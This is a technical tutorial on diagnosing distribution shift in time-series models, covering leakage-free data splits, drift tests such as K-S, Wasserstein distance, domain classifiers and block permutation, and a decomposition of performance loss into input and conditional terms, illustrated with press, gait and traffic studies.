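A random-window split randomly assigns individual windows to training or evaluation. A blocked split assigns whole stretches of a recording to one or the other. A chronological split trains on the earlier part of the recording and evaluates on the later part. A leave-one-subject-out or leave-one-device-out split keeps every recording from one person or device out of training.

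| Split | What training and evaluation data can share | What the rise in error includes |
|---|---|---|
| Random-window | Readings, recording, subject, device and period | Little of the overfitting, if windows overlap |
| Blocked | Recording, subject, device and period | Overfitting to the stretches used for training |
| Chronological | Subject and device | Overfitting and temporal shift |
| Leave-one-subject-out or leave-one-device-out | Period | Overfitting to stretches and to particular subjects or devices |

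If the spring and autumn data come from the same press, a blocked split of the spring recordings gives a suitable held-out set. If the autumn data come from presses that were not used in training, the held-out set should also come from presses left out of training. Otherwise the engineer will mistake differences between machines for differences between seasons.

A model can perform worse on new people or machines because of overfitting or distribution shift, depending on how they were chosen. If the training patients are a random sample of the patients the model will serve, a drop in performance on other patients from that population is overfitting to the sample. If the new patients come from a clinic with older patients and different equipment, part of the drop is due to distribution shift.

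With a blocked split, the model usually trains on some data from after the held-out stretch. Li proves that, for a series whose dependence on past values fades over time, the harm depends on how close this later data is to the held-out readings, not on how much of it there is. A model trained on both sides of a stretch has still seen the conditions around it, so its score is a poor guide to how it will perform next season. That is acceptable here because the held-out set only has to measure overfitting under spring conditions.

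### How large a gap to leave

Suppose each prediction uses the latest L readings and its answer depends on the next H. If the last training prediction falls at time t₁ and the first held-out prediction at t₂, the two examples share no readings when

t₂ − t₁ ≥ L + H

If a model takes 100 readings as input and predicts up to 20 readings ahead, training and test predictions must be at least 120 readings apart so that their windows share no readings. Splitting the series into blocks first, then cutting windows within each block, has the same effect.

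Neighbouring stretches can still resemble each other, for example because the tool warms up slowly. The engineer should therefore add a margin h:

t₂ − t₁ ≥ L + H + h

Li shows that if dependence fades exponentially with a time constant τ, the bias remaining after a margin of h is at most proportional to e^(−h/τ), and advises a margin of several times τ. A margin of 3τ cuts this limit to 5 per cent of its value with no margin. As a rough estimate of τ, the engineer can use the delay at which the autocorrelation of the series falls to 0.37. In Li's experiment with random numbers, the false correlation was 0.34 when the model could use immediate neighbours. It fell to 0.04 when Li removed the six nearest training examples on either side, and to zero when Li removed fourteen.

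*MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of long synthetic time series, leaves a 168-hour gap between the parts of its hourly data. Its input features use data from up to 168 hours back, so no test example uses data from the training part. But its targets use data from up to 168 hours ahead, so the target of the last training example and the inputs of the first test example can both use data from the gap. Preventing this overlap would require a gap about twice as long, or dropping the last training examples.

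Every gap between blocks discards data, which favors a few long blocks, but using too few can leave a whole category out of one part of the split. When Shamim and colleagues divided their bearing data into 16 chunks, some wear categories were missing from the test set. They switched to 44 shorter chunks to get every category into each part.

### Separating overlap from familiarity

Platte and colleagues trained networks to locate a smartphone in a disused mine from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field, using data from different phones and people. Across 112 network configurations, the median precision was 0.992 when they split the windows at random, 0.797 when they left the test phone out of training, and 0.532 when they left out both the test phone and the person carrying it.

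Among the 83 configurations with random-window scores above 0.95, those with higher scores tended to do worse on new phones and new people, so the scores were no help in choosing between them. However, the study has no blocked split with the same phones and people, so the fall from 0.992 to 0.797 mixes the effect of overlapping windows with real differences between the phones' sensors.

*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, October 2026), a gait study, includes the missing comparison. Subramanian used 306 recordings of the forces under the feet of 165 people, 93 of them with Parkinson's disease. Each model received 1.28 seconds of walking, skipped 0.16 seconds and forecast the next 0.32 seconds. Each example therefore spans 176 readings, and a new one starts every 64 readings, so neighbouring examples overlap. For the blocked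 split, Subramanian left 352 readings between blocks, twice the span of an example. The patient-held-out split kept all of a person's recordings on the same side.

The errors below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the training data. The GRU is a recurrent network, the MLP is a simple feed-forward network, and ridge regression is a linear model. Persistence uses the last reading as its prediction and requires no training.

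| Model | Random-window | Blocked | Patient-held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.1227 | 0.1393 | 0.1961 |
| MLP | 0.1460 | 0.1572 | 0.1755 |
| Transformer | 0.1442 | 0.1598 | 0.1763 |
| Ridge regression | 0.2170 | 0.2250 | 0.2458 |
| Persistence | 2.9220 | 2.9213 | 2.9319 |

The persistence baseline has almost the same error under all three splits, which suggests that the evaluation data are about equally hard and that the other models' errors rise because of what they learned. Removing the overlap raises the GRU's error by 0.017, and moving to new patients raises it by another 0.057. The GRU is the best model under the first two splits but does worse than the MLP and the Transformer on new patients.

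A gap between blocks cannot remove a person's characteristic way of walking. To test whether training on a person's gait lowers the models' error, Subramanian took the 54 people with more than one recording and tested on a recording that was absent from training. The GRU's error was 0.2177 when the training data included no recordings of the person and 0.1556 when it included another of that person's recordings. The MLP's and the Transformer's errors also fell, by about 0.02 each.

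The choice of held-out set also changes how harmful a shift appears. The recordings come from three earlier studies with different protocols and age groups, and Subramanian also trained on two of them and tested on the third. The GRU's error was then 0.215. The change of study raised the error by about 0.018 from the patient-held-out figure of 0.196, but it would seem to raise it by 0.092, five times as much, if the baseline were the random-window error.

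### Models that may have seen the test data

An engineer who uses a time series foundation model does not control its training data. The developers train the model on a large collection of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 such models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6 per cent of these had never appeared in any model's training data. Developers have used ETTm1, the electricity transformer dataset discussed above, for training.

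Leakage can also occur when the model has never seen the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment with public transport in Madrid that kept the metro series out of training. A model trained on bus, road and train traffic up to the start of the test period had a mean absolute error of 439 on the metro. When the training data for those other series also covered the test period, the error was 248.

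The team then tried a case in which few of the training series were related to the test series. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. One version was trained on index data only up to December 2019, and the other on index data that also covered the pandemic crash and the partial recovery. Up to the start of May, the average error over ten trainings was 217 for the first version and 190 for the second. The second version did better in eight of the ten. The two versions performed almost the same for the rest of the year.

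These leaks make the test error too low, so a harmful shift can look harmless. To compare models fairly, Meyer and colleagues recommend test data that begin after every model's last training date. An engineer who trains on several presses should likewise end the training recordings from all of them before the test period, since an autumn heatwave would affect every machine in the hall.

### Too little data or a missing regime

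A model can also fail because its training data lacked a regime that matters in the test. In *Severe but Harmless* (November 2026), Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye used traffic data to separate this cause from a shortage of data. Their dataset, LargeST-SD, contains 15-minute vehicle counts from 716 road sensors. They trained Graph WaveNet, a network that learns how traffic at different sensors is related, on all the weekday data and tested it on weekends. Its mean absolute error was 24.67 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 16.21 for the same network trained on ordinary data that included weekends.

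The weekday model had less training data, and none from weekends. Either difference could explain its failure, so Bishi and colleagues trained the network on three sets of equal size, with the same training budget.

| Training data | Error on weekends (mean ± standard deviation of three trainings) |
|---|---|
| Weekdays only | 29.27 ± 2.63 |
| Random subset that includes weekends | 15.35 ± 0.27 |
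| Weekends only | 15.60 ± 0.13 |

The random subset gave nearly half the error of the weekday one, so the amount of data alone does not explain the weekday model's error. The amount did matter somewhat, because training on all the weekdays, roughly two and a half times as much data, lowered the error from 29.27 to 24.67. But that is still 9 vehicles above the error of the weekend-only model, which serves as the test-period model here and shows that weekend traffic is not inherently hard to forecast. A second network, DCRNN, had an error of 28.96 after training on all the weekdays and 19.28 after training only on weekends.

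A held-out set of weekdays could not have revealed this weakness. The usual measures of distance between datasets did not reveal it either, since by those measures weekends were the mildest of the three shifts in LargeST-SD. However, the control does not show what the network lacked, since weekends may contain unfamiliar patterns, or familiar patterns may lead to different traffic on weekends.

For the press, the equivalent control is to train three models on equal numbers of runs, one on slow runs, one on fast runs and one on a random mixture, and to test all three on fast runs. If only the slow-run model fails, the engineer should record more fast runs, since more slow ones would help much less.

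### How the comparison goes wrong

Using the autumn data to decide when to stop training, or which of several models to keep, makes the autumn error look too low. With the offset sensor in the earlier example, this would have hidden the loss completely. Li estimates that picking the best of N equally good models makes the result look better by up to about √(2 ln N) standard errors, which is 2.8 points for 50 models and a standard error of 1 point. An engineer can avoid this by making such choices on separate validation blocks from spring and using the held-out and autumn sets only after the model is final. Subramanian did not use the held-out patients for model selection, early stopping or scaling the data.

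Scaling can hide a shift if the engineer calculates it from all the data. If the training readings of the water analyser AIT201 are scaled to run from 0 to 1, its lowest test reading is about −4, which is clearly abnormal. If the scaling also includes the test data, that reading becomes 0 and all the training readings fall between 0.8 and 1. Training then uses information about the test range that nobody could have had at the time. Shamim and colleagues calculate the scaling from the training windows only. They also create extra examples of rare categories only after the split, so none can end up in the test set.

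A single split date can coincide with a tool change or a holiday. Repeating the comparison at several dates shows whether the error grows gradually or jumps at one point. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes versions of this procedure in which the training period either grows with each step or moves forward at a fixed length, with or without a gap before the test block. *Drift Happens* tests a model from each cut-off date on every period, and holds out 30 per cent of the examples in each period as a reference. If training always comes before testing, the share of the data available to the earliest model and the share used for testing cannot add up to more than 1, a limit Li expresses as an inequality. Testing on 60 per cent of a recording leaves at most 40 per cent to train the earliest model, which may do badly for lack of data.

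Retraining the same network from a different random start (a new seed) can also change the result. On the bearing data, accuracy with the 44 chunks ranged from 20 to 60 per cent over five seeds, with an average of 30 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 points either way. That is precise enough to reject 99.9 per cent but not to measure a shift of 10 points. An average can also hide occasional failures. Platte and colleagues found a configuration whose average precision was well above chance, although the worst 5 per cent of its training runs fell far below it.

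More seeds do not make up for a small test set. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that overlapping windows by 75 per cent gives about four times as many windows, but not four times as many independent tests, even when the people in the test set are new. The engineer should therefore calculate the margin of error from whole recordings, machines or people, and repeat the split with different blocks as well as different seeds.

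## Measuring the shift in each sensor and checking whether it does harm

In the press example, 20 of the 23 points of error appear between the spring held-out set and the autumn test. The engineer can look for what changed by comparing the spring and autumn readings, which requires no labels. Such a comparison often finds a change, because working machines rarely stay the same for months, but it doesn't show whether that change raised the error.

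### Testing one sensor at a time

The simplest test is to compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic for each sensor. If 1,000 independent readings from each season came from the same distribution, the statistic would exceed 0.061 about 5 per cent of the time. But a plant like SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators, and if the 51 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵¹, or 93 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each sensor is tested at 0.05/51, about 0.1 per cent. This raises the cut-off only from 0.061 to 0.087, so large shifts remain easy to detect.

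Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton's *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared this approach with several others on two image collections. The test images were altered in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most of one category, to measure how often each method detected the change. With 1,000 test images, separate K-S tests on the raw pixels detected 54 per cent of the shifts. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test that compares all the pixels jointly, detected 55 per cent. Running the K-S tests on the output probabilities of an image classifier trained for the original task worked best, detecting 70 per cent. The engineer could do the same with the fault detector's outputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise found separate K-S tests with the correction hard to beat when the mean of every feature drifts.

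### How far the readings moved

With enough data, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant, so the engineer also needs a measure of size. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance by which readings must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single sensor,

W₁(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du

where F_P⁻¹(u) is the reading below which a share u of the training data falls. It equals the area between the cumulative curves that Kravchik and Shabtai used. With equally many readings from both seasons, the engineer can sort each set, pair the readings by rank and average the absolute differences. If the spring readings are 10, 12, 14 and 20 and the autumn readings are 11, 13, 17 and 27, the differences are 1, 1, 3 and 7, so W₁ is 3.

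Each distance is in its sensor's own units. To compare a force sensor with a thermometer, the engineer can divide each distance by that sensor's standard deviation in spring.

A larger distance does not necessarily mean more harm. Three of the sensor changes described earlier show this for the single-sensor detector with its threshold at 1.

| Change during the test | W₁ | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
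| Readings doubled | 1.41 | 2.9 points |
| Offset of +1 | 1.00 | 10.3 points |
| Noise added | 0.62 | 15.0 points |

Ranking the shifts by how far they move the readings gives the reverse of ranking them by harm. Doubling moves the readings furthest, but most faulty parts were already above the threshold and judged correctly, and doubling moves them further above it. The noise moves readings less on average but pushes many of them across the threshold.

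### Telling the seasons apart with a classifier

A domain classifier learns to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and it can use whole windows, including the order of the readings and the relations between sensors. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. For the press, the engineer labels spring windows 0 and autumn windows 1, in equal numbers, trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the seasons do not differ, the accuracy on n independent held-out windows approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

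With 1,000 held-out windows, an accuracy above 52.6 per cent is therefore significant at the 5 per cent level. With 100, the cut-off is 58.2 per cent. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55 per cent would exceed the cut-off 94 per cent of the time with 1,000 windows but only 26 per cent of the time with 100. In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the domain classifier detected 21 per cent of the shifts with 100 test images and 67 per cent with 10,000. It is weak on small samples partly because the data used to train the classifier cannot also be used for the test, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out.

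An accuracy near 50 per cent therefore means only that this classifier found no difference with this much data. The engineer could conclude more from A, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach, because the share of windows in any given set, including the set that the detector misjudges, can differ between the seasons by at most 2A − 1. If A were 0.52, input shift could explain at most 4 of the 20 points. A measured accuracy of 52 per cent does not show that A is 0.52, because a better classifier might reach 70 per cent.

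An accuracy near 100 per cent means that almost every window can be matched to its season, and one harmless change can be enough to cause this. If a sensor has a standard deviation of 0.01, an offset of 0.05 lets a single threshold identify the season 99.4 per cent of the time, and a clock identifies it every time. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore excludes features that steadily increase with time from its proposed drift monitor, because they separate any two periods, even if nothing else in the series changes. When the inputs are almost perfectly separable, the monitor reports that the two periods cannot be compared and recommends collecting more data or choosing a new reference period.

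The classifier also needs a blocked split, because leakage between overlapping windows can make it appear to detect a shift that does not exist. As a control, the engineer can train the same classifier to separate two parts of the spring recording. If it reaches 80 per cent accuracy there, then 85 per cent accuracy between spring and autumn is weak evidence of a seasonal change.

### Why ordinary p-values fail

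The cut-offs above assume independent readings, but successive sensor readings usually resemble each other. Suppose a thermometer records once a second, and readings k seconds apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, with ρ = 0.98. The mean of n such readings varies about as much as the mean of

n_eff = n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent readings. This number is the effective sample size. For 10,000 readings, nearly three hours of data, it is about 101.

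Suppose the spring and autumn means differ by 0.1 standard deviations, with 10,000 readings from each season. If the engineer treats the readings as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.014. The difference is seven standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a billion comparisons. With the effective sample size, the standard error is 0.14, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. The formula applies to means, but treating the readings as independent can also make chance differences in the K-S statistic and Wasserstein-1 look significant.

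In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) measured how often a permutation test raises a false alarm when two samples come from the same distribution. The test shuffles the observations between the two samples many times to estimate how large a difference chance produces. At a 5 per cent significance level, it raised a false alarm for 4 per cent of pairs of independent samples, 68 per cent of pairs in which each sample came from a simulation with correlated steps, and at least 96 per cent of pairs of synthetic sounds. Shuffling destroys the correlation between neighbouring observations, so the shuffled samples differ far less than two real recordings would.

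Their alternative, the wild bootstrap, multiplies each observation's contribution to the test statistic by a random weight. The weights change slowly over time, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring observations. This cut the false alarm rate to about 11 per cent for the simulations and to between 11 and 15 per cent for the sounds, still above the intended 5 per cent. The test detected a real change in the sound in 60 per cent of trials with the shortest recordings and 99.5 per cent with the longest.

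### Permuting whole blocks

Another solution is to permute whole blocks of readings instead of single ones. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) uses block permutation to test whether two series are related, and the same idea works for comparing two seasons:

1. Cut the spring and autumn recordings into blocks several times longer than τ, the delay at which the autocorrelation falls to 0.37.
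2. Calculate each sensor's scaled distance between the seasons and note the largest.
3. Randomly relabel whole blocks as "spring" or "autumn", keeping the number in each season the same and all the sensors in a block together.
4. Recalculate the distances, note the largest again, and repeat this a few thousand times.

The p-value is the share of results, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. Each result is the maximum over all sensors, so no Bonferroni correction is needed. The same test works for a domain classifier if it is retrained after each relabelling.

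The number of blocks limits how small the p-value can be. With four blocks from each season, there are 70 ways to assign the season labels, but swapping the two labels leaves the distance unchanged. That leaves 35 different results, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/35, or about 2.9 per cent. Ten blocks from each season give 92,378 different results.

Block permutation still assumes that, without a seasonal change, any block could have come from either season. A slow trend breaks this assumption. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports false alarms from detectors whose thresholds were set on shuffled data. On two real data streams in their natural order, these detectors raised false alarms in 68 to 99 per cent of cases, before the experiment introduced the change they were meant to find. Correcting for autocorrelation removed only some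 of these alarms, because the streams really were drifting. Setting thresholds on streams in their natural order stopped the alarms but left almost no power to detect the change.

The engineer may therefore learn more by checking whether the difference between seasons exceeds the press's normal variation. *USAD* (2026), a method for detecting manipulated inputs, suggests a test like this, which raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds an accepted range of harmless shift. If stretches of the spring recording differ from each other by up to 0.3 standard deviations and the detector works equally well on all of them, a difference of 0.3 between spring and autumn is unremarkable.

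### What tests of single sensors miss

A test that compares the distribution of each sensor's readings separately ignores the order of the readings. If a force curve rose slowly and fell quickly in spring but does the opposite in autumn, its readings may have exactly the same distribution, in which case the K-S statistic and the Wasserstein-1 distance will both be zero.

Measuring each sensor separately can also miss changes in the relations between sensors. Suppose force and temperature each follow a standard normal distribution in both seasons, but their correlation changes from +0.9 to −0.9. The distance between seasons is again zero for each sensor. A classifier that only checks whether both readings are on the same side of their averages would still identify the season correctly 86 per cent of the time. A domain classifier that receives whole windows can learn this rule, and it can also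 learn the direction of the force curve.

No test on inputs alone can detect a change in how the label depends on the input. If the plant tightens its tolerances, identical windows get different labels, but even a perfect domain classifier stays at 50 per cent accuracy because the inputs have not changed. Detecting this change requires labelled autumn data. *What Changed?* compares the losses of two classifiers to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how the labels depend on them.

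### An audit of nine traffic shifts

Bishi and colleagues, whose weekend retraining experiment showed the harm from a missing regime, also tested whether larger shifts do more harm. They used two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without further training. Each model received 512 past readings from a road sensor and forecast the next 12. The data were vehicle counts from LargeST-SD and traffic speeds from METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. The three datasets cover 1,248 sensors and about 49 million readings.

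For each dataset, the team compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group at a different location. Both sides of each comparison came from the same test period. The table gives the average Wasserstein-1 distance per sensor and the change in each model's mean absolute error. Distances are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset and shift | W₁ | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
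|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA, other location | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY, other location | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
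| LargeST-SD, other location | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In seven of the nine cases, both models did as well or better after the shift. The weekend shift had the smallest distance in LargeST-SD, but it was the only one in that dataset that raised the error. To compare all nine cases, Bishi and colleagues divided each distance by the largest in its dataset and averaged the two models' results. The rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 (p = 0.20). The correlations for the K-S statistic and the difference in means were also negative and not significant.

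These results don't show that larger shifts are safer. With nine cases, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant. Much of the negative correlation also comes from the off-peak shifts, which have the largest distance in every dataset and are easy to forecast. Among the other six cases, the correlation is +0.14.

The regimes differ in difficulty, so a model's error can fall simply because traffic is lighter. When the team compared each model's loss of accuracy with that of a historical average, the correlation was +0.02 (p = 0.98). By this standard, the other location in METR-LA no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average lost even more accuracy there. Relative to the size of the traffic flow, Chronos-2's error on LargeST-SD rises by 63 per cent off-peak, although its absolute error falls by a third.

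The weekend loss on LargeST-SD was still the largest of the nine when measured relative to the historical average, which itself had a lower weekend error than either foundation model. Nearly all of the loss came on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on Sundays. Resampling whole days gave a 95 per cent interval of 13 to 45 per cent for Chronos-2's weekend loss and −2 to 20 per cent for TimesFM's, so TimesFM's loss could be due to chance.

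The audit also shows why the unit of resampling matters. The agreement between the models' weekday and weekend rankings was 0.33, on a scale where 1 means identical. Resampling sensors gave an interval of zero width, because all the sensors recorded the same weekends, while resampling days gave an interval from 0.20 to 0.47.

### Why a large shift can leave the error unchanged

Both models use instance normalisation, which rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation before prediction and reverses the rescaling afterwards. Bishi and colleagues prove that such forecasters follow changes of level and scale. Let m(x) and s(x) be the mean and standard deviation of a window x, with s(x) > 0, and let g be the network that works on the rescaled window. The forecast is

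f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + m(x)

The proposition is that f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b for every a > 0 and every b. To prove it, multiply every reading by a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x). The rescaled window is then

(ax + b − a·m(x) − b)/(a·s(x)) = (x − m(x))/s(x)

which is the same as before. The network therefore gives the same output, and reversing the rescaling gives

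a·s(x) · g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b

Suppose a model forecasts 16 after the readings 10, 12 and 14, and the true value is 17. If the readings and the true value all rise by 100, the forecast rises to 116. The error is still 1, although W₁ is 100. If the readings, forecast and true value all double instead, the error doubles too but stays the same relative to the readings.

The result also held in the released models. Doubling a real window doubled Chronos-2's forecast exactly. Adding 1,000 changed its error by 0.78 per cent, which the team attributes to rounding. TimesFM's largest relative deviation was below 2 in 10 million.

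The proposition applies only when the whole window and the value to be forecast change together, so it doesn't cover a sensor that jumps between the last reading and the forecast. It also doesn't apply to the press, where a fault label stays the same when the sensor develops an offset.

It explains how a distance can be large without harm, but not why weekends did harm at a small distance. If level and scale were the only problem, measuring the distance on rescaled windows should have predicted harm better. When Bishi and colleagues tried this, the correlation across all 18 combinations of model and shift was −0.56, compared with −0.51 for the raw readings.

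### Where distance does predict loss

Distances have worked better for comparing separate datasets. In *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) trained two forecasting models on one dataset at a time and tested them on each of 30 datasets. The correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60 for the two training datasets they highlight, one of traffic and one of electricity use.

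Their measure, unlike the per-sensor distances in the audit, accounts for how readings within a window vary together. They scaled the data to between 0 and 1, drew 20,000 windows of 48 readings from each dataset, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each set of windows and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the fitted distributions. The 30 datasets also differ from one another far more than weekdays differ from weekends on the same roads. But several are versions of the same data, so they provide fewer than 30 independent comparisons. For a model trained on hourly Uber trips, the correlation was negative.

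The two results are compatible, because a distance may help in choosing a training dataset from very different candidates and still fail to rank the regimes of one machine. The audit covers only traffic and two models that share a form of normalisation, so other models may respond differently. The number of harmless shifts also depends on how the sensors are grouped by location, and it fell from seven of the nine to six with other groupings.

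### Checking for harm

Let M be the set of windows that the detector misjudges. If the right answer for each window stays the same, the detector's error changes by Q(M) − P(M), where P(M) and Q(M) are the shares of spring and autumn windows that fall in M. Changes in the distribution outside M can increase any measured distance without affecting the error. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to show that no monitor based on inputs alone can track harm perfectly.

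They also tested shift detectors on 14 shifts in tabular, image and text data, half of which lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 points. MMD usually detected the harmful shifts, but also raised an alarm on every batch in five of the seven harmless ones. Their own method briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new data while staying correct on labelled old data, and raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. It separated harmful from harmless shifts better than the 15 alternatives, but still raised false alarms on over 90 per cent of batches in two of the harmless cases.

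*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes other recent attempts. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Prinster and colleagues' method adapts to mild input shift and raises an alarm when the input shift is extreme or the relationship between inputs and outputs changes.

With a few labels, the engineer can check for harm more directly. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the test examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, and measuring the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the examples gave a good estimate of accuracy. In one case, they trained a model on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. The shift tests clearly detected the change, but the model's accuracy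 did not fall.

For the press, the engineer should also label some autumn windows that the domain classifier mistakes for spring. Suppose these spring-like windows make up a fifth of the autumn windows. If the detector misjudges 24 per cent of them, the same as its overall rate for autumn, the measured change in the sensors does not account for the loss of accuracy, and a conditional shift becomes more likely. If it misjudges only 5 per cent of them and 29 per cent of the other autumn windows, the loss is concentrated where the inputs changed. Even then, the sensor that changed most may not be responsible, because the tool could have worn down over the same months.

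## Attributing the loss of performance to parts of the shift

Even if most of the detector's extra errors fall on autumn windows that look unlike the spring ones, the engineer doesn't know how much of the lost performance comes from unfamiliar windows and how much from a changed relation between window and fault. More recordings may fix the first problem, but the second usually requires new labels or an extra sensor.

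### Comparing losses on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) proposed Distribution Shift Decomposition in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let L_P(x) be the detector's average loss on a window x under spring conditions, and L_Q(x) its average loss on the same window under autumn conditions. The loss can be the error rate or any other quantity that averages over windows, which rules out the F1 score. Since the window and the detector are the same, a difference between L_P(x) and L_Q(x) can come only from a change in P(Y | X).

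The engineer can make this comparison only for windows that occur in both seasons. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, whose density is

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of windows in spring and autumn. It is high for windows that are common in both seasons and zero for windows that are missing from either. The rise in loss then splits into three terms:

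| Term | Formula | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar-input term | E_S[L_P] − E_P[L_P] | Autumn has more of the windows that the detector already found hard in spring |
| Conditional term | E_S[L_Q] − E_S[L_P] | The same windows lead to more errors in autumn |
| New-input term | E_Q[L_Q] − E_S[L_Q] | The detector does badly on windows that were rare or absent in spring |

Here E_S[L_P] is the average of L_P over windows drawn from S. The intermediate averages cancel, so the terms always add up to the whole rise, E_Q[L_Q] − E_P[L_P].

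### Three regimes worked by hand

Suppose the press has three regimes, A, B and C. The spring data contain equal parts A and B, and the autumn data contain equal parts B and C. The detector's losses are as follows.

| Regime | Share in spring | Share in autumn | Loss in spring | Loss in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | – |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.40 |

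The average loss is 0.075 in spring and 0.26 in autumn, a rise of 0.185. Only B occurs in both seasons, so the shared distribution consists entirely of B.

- Familiar-input term: 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025
- Conditional term: 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02
- New-input term: 0.26 − 0.12 = 0.14

About three quarters of the rise comes from the new-input term, so the engineer should look at regime C first. But the 0.14 doesn't show why C is hard. The detector may lack training on C, the relation between curve and fault may differ there, or C may be hard for any detector. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) raises this last possibility for temporal shift in general. A test-period model helps check this. If its loss on C is 0.35, better training data would lower the detector's loss on C by only 0.05, and its overall autumn loss by 0.025.

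The 0.02 must also be interpreted carefully, because this calculation compares regimes rather than individual windows. If B contains more noisy windows in autumn, its loss can rise without any change in P(Y | X).

The boundary between the familiar-input and new-input terms is partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 5 per cent of the spring windows had come from C instead of B, and 5 per cent of the autumn windows from A instead of B, and that A and C each had the same loss in both seasons. The total rise would be 0.167, and the terms would be 0.046, 0.014 and 0.106. The familiar-input term would nearly double because a few windows from C would now count as shared. The sum of the two input terms is therefore more reliable than either alone.

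### Estimating the terms with a domain classifier

Real windows rarely fall into three neat groups, and estimating the densities p and q directly is hard when each window holds hundreds of readings. Cai and colleagues avoid this with a domain classifier, the tool introduced above for testing whether two seasons differ. The procedure has six steps:

1. Calculate the detector's average loss on the spring held-out set and on the labelled autumn windows.
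2. Calculate α, the share of the pooled windows that come from autumn.
3. Train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a window x from the pool comes from autumn.
4. Give each spring window the weight w_P and each autumn window the weight w_Q:

w_P = π / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π))

w_Q = (1 − π) / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π))

5. Calculate the weighted average loss of the spring windows, which estimates E_S[L_P], and that of the autumn windows, which estimates E_S[L_Q].
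6. Subtract consecutive averages to get the three terms.

When each season has the same number of windows, w_P is 2π, so spring windows that look more like autumn get more weight. In the three-regime example, π is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The spring windows from A and the autumn windows from C get a weight of 0, and every window from B gets a weight of 1.

The denominator corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 3,000 spring and 1,000 autumn windows, a window that is equally common in both seasons has a π of 0.25, and one that is three times as common in autumn has a π of 0.5. The formula gives them weights of 0.67 and 1, so the second counts 1.5 times as much as the first among the spring windows, as it should. Using π itself as the weight would make it count twice as much.

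The spring losses must come from the held-out set, or the decomposition will attribute overfitting to the shift. The domain classifier must also score windows that were not in its training data. Cai and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others. For a press, these parts should again be whole blocks of the recording. As a simple check, the average of π over the pool should be close to α.

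The method fails if the seasons share no windows and is unreliable if they share few. Suppose 990 of 1,000 spring windows have a π of 0.01 and the other ten have a π of 0.5. With equal sample sizes, those ten windows carry a third of the total weight, and the weighted average is about as precise as one from 85 equally weighted windows. A harmless offset in one sensor can cause this. In that case, the engineer can replace the window x with a summary Z, such as the regime, a few chosen sensors or the detector's internal features. The conditional term then measures the change in loss among windows with the same Z.

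### What the terms suggest doing

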